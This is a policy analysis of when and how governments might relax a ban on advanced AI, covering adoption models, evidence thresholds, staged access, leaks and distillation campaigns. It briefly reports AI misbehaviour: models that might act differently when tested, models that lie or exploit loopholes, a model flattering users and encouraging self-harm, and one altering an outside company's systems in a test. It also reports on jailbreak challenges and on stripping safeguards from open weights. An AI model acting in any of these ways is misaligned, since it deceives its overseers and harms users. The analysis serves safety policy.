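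In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes that assumption. He contrasts "lab learning", which needs no adoption, with learning by doing, in which a harm is more likely to be discovered the more people use the technology. He asks how each kind changes the best amount of early adoption, compared with no learning.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
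|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Research reveals harm without use | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

An optimist expects early use to do more good than harm, which in the two-period example means putting the probability of danger below 16.7 per cent. A pessimist may still accept some early use in order to learn, but would otherwise keep the ban. When adoption is reversible and the government can learn only through use, the example's limit rises to 28.6 per cent, the bottom right-hand figure in the table of thresholds. Between 16.7 and 28.6 per cent, the government expects to lose from the first period of use, but the value of what it learns makes up for the loss.

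The model also allows partial adoption, which can raise the expected value of lifting the ban even if the government cannot reverse what it opens. Suppose the chance of discovering a danger in the first period equals the share of the market that the government opens. The government cannot close that share again, but it can keep the rest closed if it finds a danger. At an 18 per cent chance of danger, lifting the ban completely would lose 1.6 on average, while keeping it gives 0. Opening about 46 per cent of the market first, and the rest only if no harm appears, would gain about 1.1 on average.

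At 15 per cent, the best first step is to open about 57 per cent, which is worth 3.4, compared with 2 for opening everything at once. The government should open everything at once only below 9.1 per cent. The limit for uninformative waiting and no recall was higher in the two-period example, at 16.7 per cent, because that example did not include the option of opening partially.

This advantage depends on whether the government can keep the rest of the market closed. A trial can be confined to one hospital, but if half the firms in an industry receive a model's weights, the rest may get them too, since any recipient can pass on a copy.

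Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as medicines and building materials do. They work less well for harms that come from how people respond. His example is AI in schools, which might discourage students at first because it makes their work harder to assess, but help them later through personal teaching. A short trial could therefore lead people to reject a useful technology. A social media algorithm might instead look harmless in a trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it.

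He is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and notes that worries about catastrophe concern more general AI systems. This distinction matters for anyone who cites his result in favour of lifting a ban early. Learning by doing is worthwhile when the first harmful episode is survivable and recall works. If either condition fails, people may learn the lesson too late to benefit from it.

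Spending on social security or cyber defence reduces the damage a bad outcome would do, which also changes the value of learning about the technology. Gans finds that when adoption is reversible and people can learn only by using the technology, such spending weakens the case for adopting faster in order to learn, because there is less damage to discover and avoid. The spending also reduces the expected harm from early use, so overall it can make the best date for lifting a ban earlier or later.

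### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

With most real technologies, people learn both from wider use and from the passage of time. For example, a side effect may become visible only after many people have used something for a long time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date. It learns as the scale grows and as time passes, and always knows at least as much as the regulator. It also has more reason to go ahead than society does, because it takes a larger share of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

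The proposed rule is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator caps the scale of the technology and, at each date, raises the cap or leaves it in place depending on what it has learned. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap, but no higher, and pays nothing. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that no other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case the model allows, given that the regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly how its interests differ from society's. The proof rests on the idea that a firm that stays below the cap must have a reason to hold back, and since the firm is keener than society, a reason good enough for the firm is good enough for society too.

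According to the second theorem, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace with a clearly better one, at least when the technology can take only a finite number of levels. A scheme whose charges fall as the firm approaches the cap could offer the same guarantee, but it would also encourage a firm with private doubts to keep going. The regulator would eventually prefer to remove that incentive, and a firm that expected this might change its behaviour in advance. The speed limit's stability is valuable for a treaty because members have less reason to suspect that the rule will change.

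The limit on training computation in the MIRI draft treaty could work this way, rising as evidence accumulated. A slower pace also gives people more time to make a technology safer, and the model can include this second benefit. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a dangerous technology become safe at some rate, which may fall as its scale grows. Both theorems still hold, with a recalculated cap.

They add that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by the time they wrote. But hindsight is a weak test of such a decision. In the two-period example, lifting the ban at a 10 per cent chance of danger turns out well nine times in ten, even though waiting for more information was the better choice.

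The theorems also assume that the regulator can see the scale of the technology and stop anyone who exceeds the cap, and that no rival trains in secret or beyond its reach. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor them.

For lifting a ban, the model's most important assumption is that the level of the technology never falls. The cap can stop rising after bad news but cannot come down, so r is zero in the model. This assumption fits published weights. Where recall has a real chance of working, a regulator could accept a higher cap than the model gives, for the same reason that the acceptable chance of danger rises with r in the two-period example.

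## Choosing the evidence to demand before each step

A required ratio, such as ten to one in favour of safety, is useful only if officials can name an observation that would provide it. Suppose a safe technology always passes a test and a dangerous one passes it one time in ten. A pass is then ten times as likely if the technology is safe, which is enough for someone who starts at even odds and needs odds of ten to one. If a dangerous technology would pass half the time, a pass is only twice as likely if the technology is safe, however elaborate the test. Officials should therefore ask how often a dangerous technology would pass any proposed test.

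Testers usually can't be sure how often a safety test would catch a dangerous technology, because they have no set of technologies known to be dangerous to try it on. They can plant faults and count how many the test catches, but planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

### What testers cannot see under a ban

While a ban holds, testers work with a few copies, selected users and equipment they control. Lifting it brings in millions of users, some of them hostile, along with hurried competitors and businesses that connect the technology to systems nobody has tested it with. Tests done under the ban are least informative about these conditions, because they arise only once the ban is lifted.

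Finke describes researchers who rewarded testers for breaking an AI model's safeguards. After about 3,000 hours of combined work, no tester had obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases, though testers had succeeded in many individual cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

A quiet period under a ban is weak evidence for a similar reason. One project that tracks AI incidents counted 370 in 2025, 211 of which it attributed to malicious actors. If that number fell to zero under a limit on training, the limit might be the reason, so we would learn little about whether it was still needed. Finke adds that anyone who wanted to keep the ban could cause incidents on purpose.

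Testers of published weights also have to examine the version that attackers will use, with its safeguards removed. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that people can strip the safeguards from some open models in minutes. In his example, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not report whether the instructions would have worked. Still, a tester who tried only the intact model might have seen it refuse and not discovered that the stripped version would answer.

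### Counting trials without an incident

Suppose each use of a technology has the same small chance p of causing an incident, independently of every other use. The chance of seeing no incident in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no incident occurs, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/n for large n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an incident. If one incident occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes about 4,700 trials.

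The next table shows how well 3,000 clean trials distinguish a technology that never causes incidents from one that sometimes does.

| True rate per use | Chance of 3,000 clean trials | Evidence for "never" against this rate | Incidents a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 20 to 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1.35 to 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.03 to 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1.003 to 1 | 1 |

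A run of trials without an incident may be enough evidence when the possible harms are minor. If a single incident could kill a million people, even a rate of 1 in a million trials would be far too high, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million incident-free trials. Those trials would also be unsafe, because any of them could cause the catastrophe the ban exists to prevent.

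Engineers often test the barriers against an accident separately. Suppose an accident requires three barriers to fail together. If each barrier passes 300 trials without a failure, that suggests each fails less than once in a hundred uses. If the barriers also fail independently, the accident rate is below about one in a million, and 900 trials have shown what would take three million trials of the whole system. Independence is an unreliable assumption against an intelligent attacker, who looks for a way around all three barriers at once.

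Ordinary trials may not be independent either. If one team writes 3,000 questions, they all reflect that team's assumptions, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would.

The bound is meaningless for a system that behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them, so repeating the same test would not have revealed the excess emissions. An AI model might do something similar without any engineer intending it. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain how a model would act in situations unlike its training, and that current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts.

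Let b be the chance that a testing method would miss a real danger however many trials testers ran. A clean result can then be at most 1/b times as likely from a safe technology as from a dangerous one. If b is 20 per cent, that limit is five to one. Adding a second method with the same chance of missing the danger raises the limit to 25 to one if the two methods fail independently. If one flaw defeats both, as when a model can detect that it is being tested, the limit stays at five to one. Once the trials run into the thousands, a government usually gains more from a different kind of test than from more trials of the same kind.

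Finke sketches two alternatives to testing a model by attacking it and counting failures. A mathematical proof could cover every possible input, but only for the property someone had written down, and many developers consider proofs for advanced models infeasible. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs by the concepts active inside it. This could reveal an aim that is not apparent from the model's behaviour in tests, though researchers have not agreed on a precise standard for success.

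### Conditions that people have proposed

Proposals for ending an AI ban are seldom this detailed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed it in late 2025. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among the signatories.

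The organisers' short text does not say how to judge whether either condition has been met, including which scientists count, how many must agree, or who would declare that the public had accepted the risk. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi cites the organisers' polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. That polling measured support for imposing a ban, so a new poll would be needed to measure buy-in for lifting it, preferably for a specific project.

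*Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats both conditions from the 2025 statement but requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", rather than that it "will" be. This small difference could also matter, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that the companies racing to build superintelligence would use it. Their agreement would then meet the condition in the declaration but not the one in the 2025 statement.

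In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, 2026) would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The pause would end once a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, regardless of what anyone had learned about safety. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The question of what evidence to demand would therefore arise at each approval instead of at the end of the pause. The newspaper considers the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

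Scher and colleagues suggest more demanding conditions for the MIRI draft but leave the details open. They would want years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also list strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored joint project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues doubt that a halt of about five years would be long enough.

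Under their treaty, however, most of the alignment record would come from models within its limits. They expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where people could not recover from a failure. A good record with weaker models would not show that those problems had been solved. Much would therefore depend on the joint project, which would keep the first stronger models in one monitored place while researchers studied them.

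### Adding recallability to Finke's criteria

Finke's survey, presented at a workshop in July 2026, is the most systematic treatment of exit conditions. It grades seven types of condition on four criteria, which Finke ranks in the following order. *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom states keep to act on their own judgement. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the parties have met the condition. *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

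None of these criteria covers whether the parties could undo a relaxation that turned out to be a mistake, so the table adds recallability. The recallability grades and all the scores are additions to Finke's grading. A low grade counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. The weights are 4 for accuracy, 3 for sovereignty, 2 for verifiability and 1 for precedent. Recallability has a weight of 4, the same as accuracy.

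| Condition for relaxing | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Score | Recallability | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 | Medium | 31 |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 21 | Low | 25 |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 19 | Medium | 27 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 19 | Low | 23 |
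| Global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | 18 | High | 30 |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 17 | Low | 21 |
| Deference to a later specification | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium | None | Depends on what the parties specify | None |

The global project gets a high grade because Finke assumes everyone outside it would remain restricted, so the new models would stay with one organisation. Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's defences, gets a medium grade because better defences reduce the damage a recall would have to prevent, but many developers might hold the new models. An agreement without an exit condition also gets a medium grade, since monitoring would continue until all parties agreed to end it. When a treaty expires or a state withdraws, monitoring may stop too. An incident-free record gets a low grade because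 people might copy the new models widely before the first incident revealed the mistake.

With these grades, the global project moves from fifth place to second and the incident-free record falls from second to fourth. If preparedness deserves only a low grade for recallability, the global project comes first. The scores depend on arbitrary weights, but any weight on recallability helps the project relative to the other conditions, because only the project has a high grade for it. Finke doubts that states would manage the coordination the project requires, and warns that the project could become powerful compared with any single member. If the treaty required a particular state to join, that state could also block the exit by refusing.

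Governments can combine conditions, as Finke's recommendation does. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state could also withdraw with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider catching up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

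The five years would have the advantage of letting the organisation see how safety research fares under the restrictions before it chose the tests. But the agreement ends unless the parties agree to extend it, so if they cannot settle what counts as evidence of safety, the result could be the relaxation that is hardest to reverse. A government worried about whether the limits could be restored would want them to continue after a deadlock. Members would then give up some of the sovereignty that Finke ranks second, and some might refuse to join.

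### Who has to prove what

The 2025 statement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" rather than a ban in the usual sense, Castanet reports.

*Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay about open-weight models by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues instead that developers should be allowed to publish weights by default. To block a release, a government would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm (mass casualties or something comparable) much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The author accepts that publication is effectively irreversible and expects an open model to cross this threshold eventually, but had seen no public evidence by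 July 2026 that one had.

Competition is part of the case for this default. If only the largest companies can satisfy a regulator, the rules may protect them from rivals without making anyone safer, and other organisations will depend on a few providers whose systems they cannot inspect. The essay instead proposes making each party responsible for what it controls, much as the law regulates carmakers, drivers and bars separately.

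The essay's demand for clear evidence of danger is hard to reconcile with its definition of catastrophe. When a release can't be recalled and waiting would teach nothing, a government should require danger to be more likely than not before blocking the release only if the harm would be no larger than the benefit. Mass casualties would normally far outweigh the benefit, so a fairly small chance of danger could justify blocking the release.

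It is more reasonable to require evidence that a block would reduce the danger. If developers abroad are about to publish an equally capable model, a government that blocks one at home gives up the model's benefits and gains a few months at most. Supporters of a block should have to show what that delay would accomplish.

MacCarthy would require safety reviews of both open and closed models and ban any that fail. He answers the objection that a ban on open weights is unenforceable by arguing that users would need a platform such as Hugging Face or a cloud provider, which American law can reach. He adds that gun laws and bans on child abuse material are worth having even though some people break them. He proposes cooperation with China to deal with foreign facilities.

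The history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that such a ban would deter ordinary businesses and many casual misusers, but would do less to stop a determined group with its own copy and chips. MacCarthy's argument is therefore more convincing for a review before a model is first published, when outsiders have no copies. In August 2026 he wrote that the US government's voluntary review programme apparently excluded open-weight models. If so, the releases that are hardest to recall received less official scrutiny than others.

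The developer usually holds most of the evidence, whoever bears the burden of proof. Meta released its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 to the public on 9 July 2026 but did not disclose until 5 August that the model had altered an outside company's systems during a security test, according to MacCarthy. A rule that puts the burden on developers should require them to report such failures before release, including those they blame on the test's set-up.

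### Whether a long pause makes the danger worse

Critics of a pause argue that demanding strong evidence can slow the research needed to produce it. Safety researchers learn by trying methods on capable models and seeing where those methods fail. If a ban confines them to older models, they may spend years on theories that don't fit the next generation. Critics say much of the theoretical work on AI safety done before capable language models existed proved to be of little use.

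They also expect a sudden jump when a pause ends. If chips keep improving while nobody may train a larger model, developers can use all the improvement at once when the limit ends. Chips whose performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years would deliver sixteen times as much per dollar after ten. Society would then go through years' worth of change in months, with less time to notice and correct mistakes. Meanwhile, developers in countries outside the ban would keep working, and they might be less careful than those who stopped.

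The MIRI draft's research restrictions would partly address the worry about a jump by letting fewer improvements accumulate. Its limit is also set in operations, so cheaper chips would not raise it. Governments that raised the limit tenfold at a time would release any accumulated gains in steps, although each step would cost developers less than it does now. The jump is a greater danger if the limit ends on a known date. Finke notes that developers confident the agreement would end could spend its final period preparing to expand.

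Scher and colleagues reply that safety researchers already have plenty of unsolved problems, since today's models still lie, exploit loopholes and fail under simple attacks. They also reject building more capable systems to automate the research, because early versions might be too weak to solve the hard problems and stronger ones would be dangerous before anyone had solved them. Useful work could therefore continue during a halt, but it might not settle how larger models behave.

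*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a trade-off in slowing development. Safety knowledge has more time to build up before each level of capability arrives, but people are exposed to the risks of each level for longer. In the baseline scenario, full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers this to 51 per cent. The best tested rule that also slows capability research improves on that by less than one percentage point.

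Gan derives these figures from assumed risks and does not offer them as forecasts. The scenario also allows a delay of at most 12 months, so it cannot show whether a halt lasting decades is justified. In the model, slowing down is worth more when safety knowledge grows without much dedicated computing power. Whether it can is close to the central question in the wider dispute. A pause gives researchers time if they can make progress by thinking and by studying existing models, but it mostly delays the evidence if they need the forbidden systems.

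A government persuaded by the critics could let a few researchers train and study larger models under guard while keeping the ban for everyone else. The critics' argument applies best to a ban that lets nobody study such models.

### Scaling the evidence to the next step

A government should demand stronger evidence for steps that are harder to reverse, gathered in conditions like those the step would create. In the ten-period example, officials should approve a step with a 90 per cent chance of successful recall only if the odds of safety are at least 9.5 to 1, and an irreversible step only if they are at least 50 to 1. If officials start at even odds, their tests can have at most about a 10 per cent chance of missing a real danger for the first step and 2 per cent for the second. If they start with only a 10 per cent chance of danger, they could approve even the irreversible step on test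 results about 5.6 times as likely if it is safe as if it is dangerous, so their tests could have an 18 per cent chance of missing a real danger.

A regulator could require an open attack challenge before allowing a hosted service to open to the public, because the public will attack the service anyway. Before allowing publication, it could require tests in which experts remove the model's safeguards and train it further for harmful tasks. Months of hosted use would provide some evidence about how customers behave, but very little about a model altered this way.

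The odds officials should demand depend heavily on the recall probability, which is a guess, and a company that wants approval has a reason to exaggerate it. If officials accept 90 per cent when the truth is 50, they will ask for 9.5 to 1 when they should have asked for 27.5 to 1. They should set a separate standard for evidence that recall works, such as requiring a rehearsal that outsiders observe.

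Small steps can also add up to a large one. If each step reduces the chance of recall to 90 per cent of its previous level, seven steps reduce it to less than half its original level, even though each looked nearly harmless. Regulators should measure how far the chance of recall has fallen since the relaxation began, as well as since the last approved step.

If training a system could itself cause a terminal disaster, the government needs the full strength of evidence before anyone trains it. But it may be unable to get that evidence without building the system. In that case, this requirement would keep the ban in force indefinitely, even if the technology were safe, and would not stop developers whom the ban fails to reach.

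## Staging access so that it can be withdrawn

If training a system is survivable, a government can gather the evidence for wider access in stages. It lets the developer open the system to a few people, watches what they do with it, and admits more people only if the results are good. This works only if someone can end the access after a bad result. Access to an AI model usually widens in five stages, and the last is the publication of its weights, after which no one can end the access.

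Some stages involve *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. With hosted fine-tuning, customers send their examples to the provider, and the altered model stays on the provider's computers.

| Stage | What people learn | What escapes | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed research | What experts can make the model do, with and without its safeguards | Staff know-how and the news that such a model works | The developer or the government |
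| Hosted access for vetted users | What skilled outsiders find, and which defences need repair | Outputs, to a known list of people | The provider, one account at a time |
| Monitored public access | How ordinary and hostile users behave | Outputs in bulk | The provider, if it can tell who its users are |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What the model does after customers retrain it | Outputs of more specialised versions | The provider, which keeps the altered weights |
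| Open weights | What independent researchers find and choose to report | The model itself | No one |

Sealed research can show how dangerous a model is in expert hands, because testers can strip its safeguards without letting anyone else do so. This stage stays reversible only while the developer keeps the weights from being stolen. If a theft went unnoticed, officials would still believe the model was sealed when it was already beyond anyone's control.

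Anthropic chose hosted access for vetted users when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company reported that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Its Project Glasswing programme gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare their defences. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 framework from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares this early access to telling a software maker about a flaw privately before announcing it.

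The repairs made at this stage last even if the provider later withdraws the model. But Anthropic did not control how long the head start lasted. It ended after about five months, when an open model with similar hacking abilities came out.

Monitored public access brings in the careless and hostile users whom vetting keeps out, but the provider can read their requests, close their accounts and change the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published with open weights. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not revert those copies.

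Hosted fine-tuning is the closest a provider can come to a trial run of publishing a model's weights. Thinking Machines argues that it offers most of the benefits of open weights, since users can adapt the model with their own data and training methods, while the provider can still monitor them and revoke access. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such a service, Tinker. It concedes that fine-tuning lets people do more harm than ordinary hosted use does.

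A provider that blocks all suspicious training data will learn little about what happens without the block. Casper and colleagues therefore expect a developer using this stage as a rehearsal to leave the data mostly unrestricted, so that the developer sees realistic misuse. That also makes the rehearsal more dangerous. Limiting access to hired attackers would reduce the danger, but they might not think of everything the public would try.

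The stages do not have to follow this order exactly. A provider decides both who may use a model and what they may do with it, so it can let a vetted security team fine-tune a model before the public can chat with it. Publication is different because developers can no longer withdraw access or moderate use afterward, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency.

### A framework without a rule for the next step

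Thinking Machines wants to publish weights and regards safe open models as public goods. Under its framework, the decision depends on whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, including how quickly organisations can patch their systems. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too risky to publish today might become safe to publish once defences improve, but the stages need not end in publication.

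The company admits that this is "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should stop the process, or how to measure whether the world is ready. It plans to publish more detailed criteria as it learns from its models.

Thinking Machines' own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, did not need such a rule because they were not at the frontier. The company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Even those versions were no more helpful with weapons or hacking than existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, and it published them.

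This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but repeating it many times can lower the standard. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk, or one reckless publication by a competitor, could justify a model that nobody would have approved at the start. NTIA also recommends measuring the additional risk of a release, but warns that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another.

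In the ten-period example, a step with a 90 per cent chance of recall needed odds of safety of 9.5 to 1, and an irreversible step needed 50 to 1. These thresholds could supply part of the missing rule. Suppose officials start with odds of 9 to 1, a safe model always passes, and a dangerous one would pass each stage half the time. Good results in sealed research raise the odds to 18 to 1, which is enough to open a hosted service. A clean period of public access raises them to 36 to 1, and a clean period of hosted fine-tuning raises them to 72 to 1. The developer could publish the weights only after this last stage, when the odds exceed 50 to 1.

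The odds double each time only if the stages would miss different dangers. People planning serious misuse who expect the weights to be released have a strong reason to behave well on the monitored service and wait. The odds could then stay at 18 to 1 however many months passed without incident.

The essay *Staged release* argues that staging seems superfluous for hosted models if a company already tests them well, keeps a safety margin and monitors use, since most releases improve only slightly on the previous model. But it adds that no company seemed to be doing all of this well, and that staging will probably matter more once a small advance could enable a catastrophe.

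Even a careful company can stage access only to its own models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which also proposes tying each level of openness to demonstrated safety, found no common standard for when to publish weights. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation.

### Rivals who repeat the work

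The best-known staged release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse, so it released the weights of four versions, from smallest to largest, over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million *parameters* (the individual numbers in the weights), came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

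OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps. It could only withhold the next model size. Today "staged release" usually refers to hosted models, where a provider can withdraw access it has already given as well as decline to expand it.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned during the nine months. OpenAI's staff monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no significant attempts at it. These people showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by May. Research partners also studied how well readers and software could recognise the model's text. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring could not rule out attempts by governments or sophisticated criminals, so the lack of attempts on the forums was mainly evidence about amateurs.

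While OpenAI was still withholding the largest version, students at two universities independently replicated it. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience in language modelling and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students adapted code from another published model, and their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the collections they tried.

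The students argued that delay works as a security strategy only if a model is hard to replicate, and GPT-2 was not. OpenAI wrote much the same in its final report, saying that motivated people could reproduce its results even if it never released the model. The cost of reproducing it kept falling. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. He used one machine with eight H100s, half the number the MIRI draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

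No serious harm from GPT-2 came to light during its nine-month staged release, so it is unclear whether the delay prevented any. The release also showed that outsiders can end a stage early by publishing an equivalent model first.

### Copies that leave early

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it had approved. Hawley (2023) and fellow senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, within days of the announcement. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to stop them from sharing the files. They thought Meta should have known that the model would spread.

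Meta had vetted its users, but it had also sent them the weights. As far as recall was concerned, it had gone directly to the last stage, because containing the weights now depended on every recipient's discretion. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the file, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 recipients leaks it. With 500 recipients, that chance is below 1 per cent. Vetting can make each recipient less likely to leak the file, but a developer that wants to keep control should let outside researchers examine the weights on its own machines.

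Hosting a model does not guarantee that its weights stay private, either. Stability AI first offered its Stable Diffusion image generator only as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper notes that substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so researchers could not have learned much from the hosted stage before the leak.

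The recall probability for a hosted stage should account for the chance of a leak. If the weights have a 20 per cent chance of leaking during a trial, a recall has at most an 80 per cent chance of working. In the ten-period example, this raises the odds of safety required to start the trial from 5:1 to 14:1.

### Users who collect the outputs

Rivals can also copy some of a hosted model's ability through distillation, without obtaining its weights. In 2026 American developers published the first detailed figures on how often this happens. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China. It attributes the campaigns below to Chinese companies using fraudulent accounts.

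| Reported in 2026 | Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | April to June | Nearly 29 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
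| September | DeepSeek | Fourteen days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | June and July | Over 3.4 million |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three campaigns. The June figure comes from a letter to US senators, which Constantin describes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September figures by company, and TuttoTech's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba, Moonshot AI e DeepSeek* (2026) puts the September total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns.

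The two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. The June letter mentioned 25,000 accounts, while the later report, which covers an overlapping period, attributes about five times as many exchanges to some 3,500 accounts. Anthropic may have discovered more of the traffic later or changed how it groups accounts. The counts are therefore better evidence that distillation happens on a large scale than of exactly how large it is.

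Other developers and the US government make similar claims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign, under way by the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

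China rejects the accusations, and the accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic supports limits on exporting chips to China and uses the campaigns to argue for them. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the American companies have also been accused of training on other people's work without permission. The number of exchanges does not show how much a rival gained from them. Nobody has published a comparison of, say, a Qwen model trained with Claude's answers and the same model trained without them.

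For a government that relies on hosted access, the most worrying pattern in the table is that companies came back after being exposed. Anthropic exposed DeepSeek and Moonshot in February and strengthened its defences, but by July it was attributing far more traffic to both. For DeepSeek, it attributed about eighty times as much traffic in two weeks as in the whole earlier campaign. A provider can close any account it identifies, but the networks that resell access then open another. One network was running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

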